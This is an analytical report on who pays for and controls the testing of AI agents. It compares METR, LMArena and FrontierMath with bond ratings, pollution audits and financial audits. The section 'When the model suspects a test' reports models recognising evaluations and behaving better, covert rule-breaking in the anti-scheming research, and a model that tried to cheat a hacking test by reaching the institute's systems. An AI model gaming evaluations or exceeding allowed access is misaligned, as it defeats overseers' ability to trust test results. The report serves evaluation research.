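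Four of the agents had their own system cards, separate from the underlying model's, including OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code, which compete in Gartner's coding-agent market. The index measures openness, and a developer might test an agent thoroughly but publish nothing. A blank entry therefore doesn't show that an agent is unsafe, but it does mean that most buyers would have to ask the developer about safety testing.

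The table sets out the arrangements as they stood in early December 2026.

| Body | What it examines | Who pays | Who grants access | Who can limit publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | Dangerous abilities, autonomous behaviour, safeguards | British taxpayers | Developers, voluntarily | Terms not public |
| METR | What agents can do alone, and whether companies could control them | Donors; developers supply free use of models | Developers | Anthropic can redact, and METR can disclose that it did so; Anthropic's earlier veto has ended |
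| Apollo Research | Scheming and deception | Mainly grants at first | Developers | Developers choose what enters their system cards |
| LMArena (now Arena) | Which answers people prefer | Investors, and developers that buy evaluations | Developers, for unreleased models | Developers need not release a model that scored badly |
| Artificial Analysis | Ability, speed, price, guessing | Subscribers and companies that commission tests | Nobody, for models on general sale | No known veto over public results |
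| AIUC-1 | Security, safety and reliability of one agent | The vendor | The vendor | The vendor need not show a failed audit |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | How a company manages AI | The company | The company | The company need not show a failed audit |
| AI Agent Index | What developers disclose | Academic project; developers do not pay | Nobody; it uses public documents | Developers can comment only |

The organizations that can examine a system most closely depend most on the developer's consent. Those that don't need consent can examine only products on general sale or documents the developer chose to publish. Government funding means testers don't have to rely on developers for money, but they still rely on them for deeper access.

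### FrontierMath and its sponsor

In November 2024 Epoch AI, a non-profit research group, released FrontierMath, a test made up of hundreds of new and very difficult mathematics problems. More than 60 mathematicians wrote the problems, which were kept private so that models could not learn the answers in training. The best models at the time solved fewer than 2 per cent. On 20 December OpenAI announced that its new model, o3, had solved about 25 per cent.

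That same day Epoch revised its paper on the test to say that OpenAI had supported the work. Most readers learned of this only in January 2025, from posts on the forum LessWrong. OpenAI had commissioned the problems and had access to most of them and their solutions. Several contributors said they had not known this when they wrote their problems.

Tamay Besiroglu, one of Epoch's leaders, said its contract had barred it from disclosing the partnership until around the time of o3's launch. He accepted that Epoch should have bargained harder for the right to tell its contributors. He said that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems, and that Epoch was holding back a set OpenAI had not seen so it could check the results itself.

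When OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, Epoch tested it and got a score of about 10 per cent, lower than OpenAI's own result. The released model differed from the one OpenAI had tested in December, OpenAI may have let its version compute for longer, and Epoch used a different selection of problems, so the gap does not prove that OpenAI had trained on the answers.

There is no good evidence that OpenAI cheated. The funding still mattered, because when OpenAI reported the 25 per cent score in December, readers could not have known that it had paid for the test and could read most of the answers. Epoch now states on its website what OpenAI owns and can see. Disclosing this with the first result takes almost no effort and does much more good than disclosing it after the headline.

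### Private testing on LMArena

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined about two million votes on LMArena for 243 models from 42 providers. It found that LMArena had let a few large developers privately test many versions of a model before release. Meta tested 27 in the months before it launched Llama 4. A developer could then release the version that scored best, and the public never saw the others' scores.

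Publishing only the best of many versions' scores inflates the result even when the versions are equally good. If each version gets 1,000 votes in fairly even contests, its score has a standard error of about 11 points. The highest score among 10 equally good versions will then be about 17 points above their true score on average, and the highest among 27 will be about 22 points above. A 22-point lead means winning 53 per cent of votes, a difference nobody would notice in use, but it could move a version up several places at the top of a crowded leaderboard.

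Real versions also differ in quality, so choosing among them gains more than this. That extra gain is genuine if customers get the version that was tested. Meta entered a version of Llama 4 tuned for conversation, which came second, but released a different version, which ranked 32nd when LMArena tested it later. LMArena said Meta had not interpreted its policy the way LMArena expected, and changed the rules.

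Singh and colleagues also found that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all the votes and conversations, while 83 models with openly available weights had received less than 30 per cent between them. Training on such data can help a model do well on the leaderboard. In one experiment, it raised performance on a test resembling LMArena's questions by up to 112 per cent. The paper also reported that LMArena had quietly stopped showing 205 of the 243 models to voters.

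LMArena replied that the paper contained factual errors and misleading claims. It said that its policy on testing unreleased models had been public since March 2024, that any provider could submit as many models as it liked, and that it was not unfair for one provider to submit more than another. It also refused to publish scores for unreleased models because the public could not use those models or check the results. LMArena said that the paper's simulation of the gain from picking the best version used unrealistic assumptions.

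The reply addresses unequal treatment fairly well, at least if small developers knew about the offer and could afford to use it. It does less about selection, because the winner's score would be too high even if every developer had tested 27 versions. New votes after release would gradually correct this. So would a note beside each score giving the number of versions the developer had tried, without revealing anything about the unreleased ones.

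### METR at Anthropic

From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR studied how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. This is only loosely related to the bank's coding agent, but the faster models improve, the sooner any test of them goes out of date. METR used the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff, who interviewed Anthropic employees about fifteen times and studied internal data. It took no fee, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

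METR's main finding was that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR was quite uncertain, and would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. Scores on a composite of many benchmarks had grown 1.9 times as fast as before, and other reasonable analyses of the same data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the increase.

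Anthropic had the right to redact anything not already public from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR says at the top of the report that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the material was confidential and "could accelerate other AI developers". METR could still list the kinds of evidence it had seen, including estimates of algorithmic progress, but could not describe their contents.

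Anthropic's reason for the redactions is plausible. A rival that learned which methods had sped up Anthropic's research might copy them, and people who worry about the pace of AI have reason to prefer that it doesn't. But the redactions also protect Anthropic's commercial position and make an unwelcome finding harder to examine, and outsiders can't judge how much of the material was dangerous to release. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

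The access was still useful, because no outsider could have reached METR's conclusions from the public version. In August, Anthropic had said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, though "not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that in the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just under two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but thought that they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

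Smaller details also show that Anthropic had more power than METR. Partway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing between safety and other work, before METR had reached a conclusion. One METR employee on the project had discussed a job at Anthropic, received an offer and turned it down, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the work. METR disclosed both facts. It was also unusually frank about its own incentives, noting that it might lose access in future if it criticised redactions.

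On 27 November, Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons committee on business and science, requested the full report, including the missing evidence. Anthropic refused on 4 December. White (2026), in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, accepted that the refusal makes it hard for others to verify METR's work and called this a trade-off that the company continues to assess. The same day, Byrne (2026), in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, asked for a confidential copy by 11 December. His request is a fair test of Anthropic's reason for refusing, because a committee that kept the report secret would not speed up any rival.

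Readers of METR's assessment, much like readers of a Magic Quadrant, have to trust the judgement of experts who saw evidence that readers cannot. METR does at least mark where evidence is missing and say who removed it.

### When the model suspects a test

Even an honest, unredacted evaluation that the developer didn't pay for can mislead, because an agent may recognise that it is being tested and behave better than it would for a customer. In December 2026 the AI Security Institute reported, in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96 per cent of cases. An alignment evaluation tests whether a model acts as its developers intend, for example by giving it an opportunity to deceive them.

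Suppose a model behaves perfectly whenever it suspects a test, and otherwise attempts something harmful in a fraction *r* of tasks. If it suspects a test in a fraction *a* of the evaluator's runs, then

measured rate = (1 − *a*) × *r*.

When *a* is 0.96, the evaluator measures only 1/25 of the true rate. A model that would attempt harm once in 1,000 ordinary tasks would appear to do so once in 25,000. A bank planning 100,000 tasks a year would therefore expect four attempts, when the true rate implies 100.

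This is close to the worst case. A model that considers whether it is in a test may decide that it isn't, or act the same way regardless. It may also suspect a test during real work for the bank, and would then behave well there too. The finding concerns one early version of one model, and the 96 per cent figure measures suspicion, not a change in behaviour.

Other research suggests that models behave somewhat differently when they suspect they are being tested. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen and colleagues, 2025) describes how researchers at Apollo Research and OpenAI trained two OpenAI models to avoid covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or withholding information. The rate of covert actions fell from 13 per cent to 0.4 per cent for o3 and from 8.7 to 0.3 per cent for o4-mini, but the trained models also recognised tests more often.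 Covert actions became rarer when the researchers edited the models' written reasoning to state that the situation was a test, and more common when they edited it to state the opposite. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from the models recognising the tests, though probably not all of it.

An evaluator could look only at the runs in which the model showed no suspicion. If it showed suspicion in 96 per cent of 1,000 runs, 40 would remain. If the model did nothing harmful in those 40, the rule of thumb for events that have not yet occurred puts the upper limit on its rate of harmful behaviour at 3 ÷ 40, or 7.5 per cent, which is far too high to reassure a bank. Those runs might also be unusual in some way that made the model less suspicious. Apollo faced this problem with Claude Opus 4.6 in early 2026. Its preliminary tests found no glaring misbehaviour, but the model mentioned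 being tested so often that Apollo did not think it could learn much without much more work, so it gave no formal assessment.

Developers who train a model on situations that resemble the tests may unintentionally teach it to do well on the tests and little else. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, writes that outsiders find it hard to tell whether this has happened, and that researchers have no settled way to measure whether an AI system would try to escape human control. She worries that people are talking about auditing AI companies before auditors have the science they would need.

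A faulty test can also mislead. The AI Security Institute describes a hacking test that no model could solve because staff had set it up wrongly. One model kept trying to cheat, and ran code on an outside service to try to reach the institute's systems, which set off a security alert. If the cheating had worked and gone unnoticed, staff might have recorded it as skill. The institute treats its counts of cheating as lower limits because its monitor may miss some cases.

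Evidence from ordinary use avoids some of these problems. For its May report, METR gave little weight to tests designed to measure a model's inclinations. It drew instead on incidents described in system cards, incidents companies had reported privately, and cases where agents had cheated on METR's own tasks. It is hard to calculate rates from the incidents companies report, because they choose which to report and outsiders rarely know how many tasks the agents did without trouble. The bank's own logs would solve both problems, but only after it had bought the agent.

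### Which results reach the analyst firms

No public document appears to show that Gartner, Forrester or IDC uses results from METR, Apollo Research, the AI Security Institute or the AI Agent Index to rank agents. Gartner lists vendors, clients, reviews and financial data as the sources for its rankings. Analysts may still read system cards and outside evaluations, and the governance scores in the companion report could reflect them. But only clients can see those scores, and they could not tell from the scores which sources the analysts used.

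Certificates are the most likely to affect the rankings, because a vendor can list them in a questionnaire and an analyst can check them in minutes. But a certificate such as ISO/IEC 42001 would add information about the company's management, which the rankings already cover fairly well.

The other results are hard to use because evaluators mostly test models, while Gartner ranks products. An analyst could learn something from METR's evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5 about every agent that runs on it, but little about the permissions and instructions that each vendor adds. A safety score would require testing the finished product and each model that customers commonly use with it.

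A bank with a Gartner subscription can book a call without waiting for the method to change, and ask which outside evaluations the analysts read before they scored the four Leaders. It can also ask each vendor for the most recent results on the exact model and settings the bank plans to use.

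## What happens when the rated company pays the rater

A vendor that wants its agent certified under AIUC-1 pays for the audit, and a developer that lets an outside group test its models can refuse access the next time. Both arrangements give the tester a reason to be lenient. Nobody appears to have measured how much this incentive changes the results of AI safety tests, but economists have measured its effect in bond rating, pollution control and accounting, where the company being examined usually chooses and pays its examiner. In the bond market this arrangement is called issuer-pays, after the company or government that issues the bonds to borrow money.

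### When a lenient report is worth the risk

Suppose a vendor will pay a tester a fee *f* for a good report and nothing for a bad one, and the tester finds a serious fault. If the tester hides the fault, it collects the fee. But there is a chance *p* that somebody will find out, and the tester would then lose future income worth *R*. Hiding the fault pays if

*f* > *p* × *R*.

Take a fee of $100,000 and future income of $2 million.

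| Chance of being caught | Expected loss | Does hiding the fault pay? |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | $60,000 | Yes |
| 5% | $100,000 | It makes no difference |
| 20% | $400,000 | No |

Many testers would refuse at any price, so the formula measures only how strong the temptation is. A tester can also give in without deciding to lie, by settling each doubtful result in the vendor's favour.

Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro (2010), in *The Credit Ratings Game*, derive this condition for credit rating agencies, which judge how likely borrowers are to repay. In their model, an agency privately learns whether a bond looks good or bad, though it is sometimes mistaken. It shows the issuer a proposed rating, and the issuer pays only if it wants that rating published. An honest bad rating therefore earns the agency nothing. An agency that rates a bad bond good gets its fee, but if the borrower defaults, investors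 discover the lie and ignore the agency from then on.

In this model, *p* is the chance that the agency was right to think the bond was bad, multiplied by the chance that a bad bond defaults. If the agency is right 90 per cent of the time and a fifth of bad bonds default, *p* is 18 per cent, and lying for $100,000 is not worth the risk. In a boom, perhaps only 3 per cent of bad bonds default, so *p* falls to 2.7 per cent and the same agency has a reason to lie. Bolton and colleagues conclude that agencies are more likely to inflate ratings in good times, because failures are rarer and more investors take ratings at face value.

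They also find that an agency has more reason to favour an issuer that brings it a lot of business. Before the 2008 financial crisis, agencies rated large numbers of securities backed by home loans, and a few firms arranged most of the deals. In a sample that American regulators examined, 12 arrangers accounted for 80 per cent of the business. An agency that offended one of them risked losing the fees from many future deals.

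### Shopping for a good result

A vendor can get an undeserved pass even if every tester is honest. It can approach several of them and publish only the most favourable result, which is called evaluator shopping. If a bad product passes one test with probability *q*, the chance that it passes at least one of *n* tests is

1 − (1 − *q*)^*n*.

The table uses a *q* of 0.1. For the last column, suppose that half of all products are good, that a good product passes a test 90 per cent of the time, and that every vendor with a pass advertises it.

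| Tests tried | Chance that a bad product passes at least one | Share of products with a pass that are good |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 90% |
| 2 | 19% | 84% |
| 5 | 41% | 71% |
| 10 | 65% | 61% |

These figures assume that the tests are independent and that vendors can keep their failures private. If five testers ran the same checks and always got the same answer, a bad product would pass all five or none, and its chance of getting a pass would stay at 10 per cent. Real testers probably fall somewhere between identical and independent. If failures were public, a buyer could see that a product had failed four tests out of five. A buyer who sees only the pass doesn't know *n*, so she can't correct for it.

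Skreta and Veldkamp (2009) modelled ratings shopping with agencies that always report truthfully. As Bolton and colleagues summarise the model, noisier ratings give issuers more opportunity to exploit naive investors. This makes sense, because an issuer gains nothing from a second rating that is certain to match the first.

Bolton and colleagues find that competition between rating agencies can make matters worse. A second agency could give investors more information, but it also gives the issuer another chance at a good rating, and under a broad range of conditions the market works better with one agency than with two. This result calls for some caution because the model fixes the agencies' accuracy, so competition cannot improve it. It does fit evidence from corporate bonds, where Becker and Milbourn (2011) found that competition from a third agency, Fitch, lowered the quality of ratings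 from the two largest, Standard & Poor's (S&P) and Moody's.

If issuers had to pay before they saw a rating, the agency would gain nothing on that rating by inflating it, but the issuer could still shop among agencies and withhold a bad rating. Bolton and colleagues therefore recommend requiring both advance payment and publication of every rating. They add that an agency sure of its fee may do less careful work.

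### Bond ratings after S&P began charging issuers

Rating agencies used to make their money by selling ratings to investors. Moody's began charging issuers in 1970, and S&P did the same in July 1974. During those four years, both agencies rated many of the same bonds, but issuers paid Moody's while investors still paid S&P.

Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2011), in *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?*, compared Moody's and S&P's ratings of corporate bonds issued between 1971 and 1978. Before S&P began charging issuers, it rated the same bond lower than Moody's did. Afterwards the difference disappeared, as S&P's ratings rose by about a fifth of a rating category on average. The higher rating cut the interest rate by roughly 0.1 percentage points, which saved the issuer about $51,000 a year at 1974 prices.

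The comparison with Moody's is useful because both agencies' ratings should have risen if the economy had simply made companies safer. *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* (2012) also reports that S&P's ratings rose only for bonds with higher expected fees or lower credit quality, for which the agency or the issuer had more to gain from a generous rating.

But the study can't show which agency was right before 1974. An issuer that pays an agency may also tell it more, so S&P's higher ratings could have been better informed. Some evidence supports this, since more optimistic ratings from agencies paid by issuers were followed by higher profits. Both explanations could be true, and they are hard to separate using 50-year-old bonds.

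More recent evidence makes the conflict of interest harder to dismiss. Herpfer and Maturana (2025), in *Who Prices Credit Rating Inflation?*, studied loans whose interest rate depends on the borrower's credit rating. Disney took out such a loan in 2005, with a limit of $2.25 billion. Its interest rate would stay the same if S&P lowered its rating from A+ to A, but a further downgrade to A− would cost Disney up to $225,000 more a year. An agency that judged only Disney's finances would treat the two downgrades the same way.

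Herpfer and Maturana found that agencies were less likely to downgrade a client, and slower to do so, when a downgrade cost the client more. When that cost was one standard deviation higher, the chance of a downgrade in any quarter was 0.67 percentage points lower, a relative fall of 26 per cent. The effect was stronger for clients that were potentially more profitable, and when the agency's own rating determined the interest rate.

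Ratings shopping cannot easily explain these results, because many of the comparisons follow the same loan after the borrower has signed it. Borrowers might have hidden bad news from the agencies, so Herpfer and Maturana looked at companies hit by a collapse in commodity prices, which nobody could hide, and found the same pattern. They accept that each test has possible alternative explanations, but it is difficult to think of one that fits them all.

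The agencies' behaviour was much the same from 2001 to 2016. After the financial crisis, S&P and Moody's reached large settlements with the US government over inflated ratings of mortgage securities and renewed their commitment to quality. Herpfer and Maturana found no sign that either step weakened the link between a client's costs and its rating.

Research summarized in the Review of Finance showed that the agencies also gave their most optimistic ratings to whichever type of debt earned them the most at the time. In 2005, securities built from bundled loans earned them 2.5 times as much as corporate bonds, but by 2009 corporate bonds earned them more.

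### Pollution audits in Gujarat

Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required its more polluting factories to have a yearly environmental audit. The factory hires and pays an auditor, who visits three times a year, measures its air and water pollution, and sends a report to the factory and the state regulator. The safeguards were strict on paper. An audit firm could work for the same factory for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could ban auditors who filed false reports.

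Factories paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while a proper audit of a typical textile factory cost about 40,000. Many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran a two-year experiment with the regulator at 473 factories. They changed four things about the audits at about half of the factories, chosen at random, and kept the old system at the rest.

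| Change | How it worked | Evidence of its separate effect |
|---|---|---|
| Assignment | The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to use that auditor | None |
| Flat fee from a central pool | Each auditor got 45,000 rupees per factory, whatever the report | None |
| Back-checks | Engineering colleges repeated a random 20 per cent of the readings, unannounced, usually within a couple of weeks | Tentative; auditors reported more accurately at factories under the old system after a surprise back-check |
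| Pay for accuracy, second year only | The most accurate half of auditors got 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000 | Reported pollution jumped by 0.257 standard deviations when the payments began |

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also repeated readings at a sample of factories under the old system. Auditors had reported that 7 per cent of these factories exceeded the legal limit for particles in the air, but the colleges found that 59 per cent did. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings were between 75 and 100 per cent of the limit, compared with only 19 per cent of the colleges' readings. The auditors seem to have written down numbers that would not attract attention.

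Under the old system, auditors falsely reported compliance in 29 per cent of readings across all pollutants. The four changes together cut false reports by about 80 per cent, but some remained. Auditors in the new system still reported 39 per cent of particle readings as just below the limit, compared with 14 per cent in the back-checks.

In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems at once, and these firms reported more truthfully at the factories where they had been assigned and paid centrally. The improvement therefore did not come from replacing bad auditors with good ones. This is perhaps the most useful finding for other markets, because it suggests that a tester's honesty under one arrangement may not predict its honesty under another.

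Duflo and colleagues had too few factories to test each change separately, so they introduced the changes together, and the experiment can't show which mattered most. The jump when accuracy pay began suggests that the pay helped, but this evidence comes from comparing one year with the next, not from randomisation. Accuracy pay also can't explain the whole effect, because reporting had already improved in the first year, when back-checks carried no stated penalty.

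The changes also probably depended on one another. Without back-checks, auditors might have kept the higher fee without doing better audits. Back-checks would have been less effective if factories could still choose their auditors, because auditors known for leniency would still have found work.

Pollution also fell at the factories in the new system. Six months after the last audits it was 0.21 standard deviations lower, mostly because the worst polluters had cut their discharges into water. The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed. Honest reports changed the behaviour of the worst polluters because they were the most likely to face severe penalties. The regulator threatened closure or cut off electricity in fewer than 10 per cent of cases where a factory was slightly over the limit, but in more than 70 per cent of cases where the reading was over ten times the limit.

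The researchers tentatively put the cost at about $1,300 per factory and the benefit at $7,300. They are cautious about applying the results elsewhere, and they note that the colleges might have begun to collude with the auditors if the scheme had run longer.

### Financial audits after Enron

A company also chooses and pays the accountants who audit its books. Until 2002 American audit firms mostly supervised one another through peer review. That year, after accounting scandals at Enron and other companies, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board to inspect, investigate and fine the auditors of listed companies. The Act also limited the other services that auditors could sell to companies they audit, though it left companies paying their auditors. Three former heads of the US securities regulator wanted companies to have to change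 auditors regularly, but Congress did not require it.

Gipper, Leuz and Maffett (2015), in *Public Audit Oversight and Reporting Credibility*, tested whether the inspections made investors trust company accounts more. They reasoned that if two companies report the same surprise in their profits, the share price should move further for the company whose figures investors trust more. They measured share prices over the three days around each announcement.

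The board started with limited inspections of the four largest audit firms in 2003. From 2004 it fully inspected firms with more than 100 listed clients every year and smaller firms every three years. Gipper and colleagues could therefore compare companies whose auditors had already been inspected with companies whose auditors had not. For the large firms, they compared clients with foreign companies listed in the United States, whose auditors the board did not inspect at first.

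After inspections began, share prices responded almost 20 per cent more strongly to the same surprise. The Act made other changes at about the same time, including to the rules on companies' internal controls, but the effect was even stronger among companies exempt from the main audit requirement for those controls. The effect was not concentrated among former clients of Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor, as it probably would have been if investors had only been recovering from the scandal.

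This is good evidence that inspections raised investors' confidence, but not that they made audits more accurate, since investors can be reassured for bad reasons. One measure of accuracy is restatements, in which a company corrects accounts it has already published. O'Bannon (2014) reports a study by the accounting professor Susan Scholz, which found that restatements fell substantially in number and severity over the ten years after the Act. The Center for Audit Quality, which represents audit firms, commissioned the study. Fewer restatements could also mean that companies found fewer of their errors, though the stricter inspections make this less likely.

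Coates and Srinivasan (2014), in *SOX after Ten Years*, reviewed 120 papers on the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. They cite surveys in which informed people said financial reporting had improved, and found that direct costs were disproportionately high for smaller companies but declined over time. According to The D&O Diary's *Looking at the Costs and Benefits of SOX* (2014), they also concluded that it is hard to show that the Act was beneficial overall. This is partly because the Act covers nearly every listed company, which leaves few others for comparison.

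Both reforms raised the chance of being caught, which is *p* in the formula. The Gujarat reform also made the fee independent of the result, while the American reform left the payment unchanged.

### How far reputation restrains raters

Rating agencies often argue that no single fee is worth losing investors' confidence. *An empirical analysis of changes in the relative timeliness*, a study of agencies paid by issuers and by investors, sets out this argument. The argument has considerable merit. S&P's ratings rose by only a fifth of a category after 1974, although an agency with no reputation to lose could have rated every bond excellent. In the loan study, agencies still issued about three-quarters as many downgrades when a downgrade was more expensive for the client.

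Customers notice reputation. Gipper and colleagues found that share prices respond less to a company's profits when investors have reason to doubt its auditor. In Gujarat, Duflo and colleagues found some evidence that auditors known for accuracy could charge more, even though most reports in that market were unreliable. Arthur Andersen went out of business after Enron, so *R* can be as large as the whole firm.

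Arthur Andersen also shows the limits of the argument, because it had a great deal to lose and still approved Enron's accounts. In a large firm, a few people make decisions that put the whole firm's *R* at risk. A partner whose career depends on one client gets most of the benefit of keeping that client but bears only a small part of the loss if the firm collapses.

Reputation also works only if the people who rely on a rating can tell when it is generous. The banks that made the loans Herpfer and Maturana studied seem to have known about the conflict. Their margin over the benchmark interest rate was about 6 per cent higher when the cost of a downgrade was one standard deviation higher. But investors who later bought the loans demanded much less extra for the risk. The banks were also more likely to sell these loans and sold them faster. The banks were best able to punish a lenient agency,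 but they could protect themselves by selling the loans to investors who knew less.

A competing rater with a different source of income may help. Herpfer and Maturana cite Xia (2014), which shows that ratings paid for by investors can discipline the agencies that charge issuers, presumably because a large gap between the two ratings embarrasses the more generous agency.

### Analyst firms, which both sides pay

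Gartner depends much less on the companies it rates than the bond agencies do. Vendors provide under a quarter of its contract value and buyers provide the rest, so Gartner has a large *R* to protect. Its position is closer to S&P's before 1974 than after, which suggests that deliberate inflation should be less common in its charts than in modern bond ratings.

Payment from users can bias ratings too. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018) describes research in which ratings paid for by investors leaned towards the position the client already held, though less so when the rated company had sophisticated investors. Software buyers also have a stake in the ratings. Sergio, the IT manager in Pollock and Williams's study, was a Gartner client who badly wanted the supplier he had already chosen to move up the chart. Similarly, a bank that has just signed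 a five-year contract with a Leader would not want it demoted. This pressure is probably weaker than that of a direct fee from a vendor, because buyers have chosen different vendors and their wishes partly cancel out.

Lucas (2023), in *Getting Rid of Issuer Pay Will Not Improve Credit Ratings*, argues that ending issuers' payments to rating agencies would not in itself make ratings more accurate, but that income from investors might. Analyst firms already have such income, but their rankings can't be checked against outcomes the way bond ratings can. A bond eventually defaults or doesn't, whereas no later event will reveal that an analyst placed a friendly client slightly too high on a chart.

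This matters because a large *R* does not deter favours when *p* is tiny. Suppose a small favour to a vendor had a 1 in 1,000 chance of costing Gartner $39 million, or 1 per cent of its annual income from buyers. The expected loss would be $39,000, about a tenth of an average client's yearly subscription.

Vendors pay no fee for a position on a Magic Quadrant. Their closest equivalent to the issuer's payment in Bolton and colleagues' model is buying reprints. A vendor buys a reprint after seeing the result, and is much more likely to buy one if the result is good. The similarity is only partial, because every chart has some Leaders and Gartner can sell reprints whoever they are. But Gartner would probably sell more reprints of a chart with six Leaders than of one with four.

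A vendor can choose which firm's chart to advertise, though it cannot withdraw from an unfavourable Magic Quadrant. If a mediocre vendor had a 25 per cent chance of being named a Leader by each of Gartner, Forrester and IDC, and the three ratings were independent, it would have a 58 per cent chance of being named a Leader by at least one. The true figure would be lower because all three firms look at many of the same facts. The other two results would be public, at least to subscribers, so a bank can largely correct for this by asking each vendor for its position with all three firms.

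### Testers of AI agents

Bolton and colleagues assume that when a bond defaults, investors can tell whether the agency lied, and they admit that this is difficult in practice. It would be even harder with an AI agent, because a tester suffers for a lenient report only if somebody discovers that the agent did something harmful, connects the harm to the test and blames the tester.

Suppose a badly behaved agent has a 50 per cent chance of causing an incident that becomes public within a year. If it does, there is a 30 per cent chance that anyone compares the incident with the test report, and then a 20 per cent chance that the tester gets the blame. The tester's overall chance of being blamed is 3 per cent, so if blame would cost it $2 million of future income, its expected loss is $60,000, less than a $100,000 fee. These numbers are invented, but the obstacles to blaming the tester are real.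 A bank may prefer to keep an incident quiet, and by the time one happens the vendor may have replaced the model that was tested. The tester could also say, perhaps truthfully, that the bank had given the agent more access than the test allowed for, or that the agent had recognised the test and behaved better than usual.

If a second party repeated one in five evaluations, the rate of back-checks in Gujarat, and always spotted a hidden fault, *p* would be at least 20 per cent, and hiding the fault would no longer be worthwhile. But a pollution auditor and a back-checker could measure the same chimney with the same equipment and compare the result with a legal limit. Testers of AI agents have no agreed limit, and they often disagree about what to measure.

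Chance makes the comparison harder. If an agent does something destructive once in every 1,000 tasks, an honest tester who runs 1,000 tasks has a 37 per cent chance of seeing nothing wrong. A back-check that finds one or two destructive actions therefore does not prove that the tester was dishonest or careless. Pollution readings also vary from day to day, but the Gujarat scheme averaged each auditor's errors over many readings. A tester with only a few clients a year could not do that.

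The same noise makes it easy for a vendor to shop for a good result. If five honest testers each ran 1,000 tasks with this agent, there would be about a 90 per cent chance that at least one of them saw no destructive action. The vendor could publish that report without lying. The 90 per cent figure assumes the results are independent, which is fairly reasonable because they differ only by luck. A vendor can also get more tries by entering several versions of its product, as developers did on LMArena.

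Errors in AI testing are in some ways easier to find than errors in bond ratings. A bond issue defaults at most once, but a tester can give an agent the same task thousands of times. Anyone can buy a coding agent on general sale and check a published result without the vendor's permission. A tester that overlooks a common fault should therefore face a serious threat of exposure, but the threat should be weak if the fault appears once in 10,000 tasks or only in a model that nobody outside the company can use.

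Refusing fees helps, but it doesn't reduce *f* to zero. METR takes no money from the developers it assesses, yet it has noted that it could lose access if it criticised their redactions. For a group whose research depends on access, that loss could matter more than a fee. Only a few companies build the most capable models, so a tester that offends one of them may lose a large share of its work, as a rating agency could by offending one of the 12 arrangers of mortgage deals.

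The worst polluters in Gujarat cleaned up because the regulator could close them down. Vendors of AI agents face no regulator that reads every test report, so the penalty for a bad result would have to come mainly from customers who refuse to buy and insurers who charge more. If banks keep buying from a vendor whose agent has failed an unbiased test, the vendor has little reason to fix it.

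## How a market for AI agent safety evaluation could be designed

Illinois will require the largest AI developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. California must set up a scheme for approving AI testers by 2028, though developers will not have to use them. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed account of how such testing could work. Miles Brundage works at AVERI, which promotes audits of AI companies. Some of his co-authors work for METR, Apollo Research and the company behind AIUC-1, which would all get more work if governments adopted the paper's plan.

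Whoever designs this market has to decide who pays, who picks the evaluator, what the evaluator may see, who controls publication, who checks the evaluators, who is liable for mistakes and when a result expires. A bad decision on one of these can undermine a good decision on another. For example, if a common fund paid every evaluator but developers still chose their own evaluators, lenient evaluators would get the most work.

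### Who pays

The developer can pay the evaluator directly, as vendors do under AIUC-1. This is the easiest arrangement to set up, because the developer has the money and wants the certificate. California's SB 813, which the governor signed on 9 September 2026, permits it. The text on GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) allows an approved tester to charge "reasonable market rates" but prohibits fees that depend on the result, so a vendor can't pay only for a pass. But the evaluator will still want next year's contract, and Brundage and colleagues warn that this desire alone can influence a report.

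Buyers could pay for evaluations instead. If an evaluation costs $250,000, 100 banks could split the bill at $2,500 each, a trivial amount for a bank. But a bank that contributed nothing could read the published result for free, so each has a reason to leave the bill to the others. The banks that paid could keep the report to themselves, as Gartner's subscribers do, but then nobody else would learn from it.

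Brundage and colleagues think insurers deserve particular attention, because an insurer loses money when it underestimates a risk. That gives it a reason to test for harms that its policies cover, such as the cost of restoring deleted files. It has much less reason to test for harms to people who could never claim from it. Taxpayers can fund those tests, as they do at the AI Security Institute, though a government may take less interest in ordinary products.

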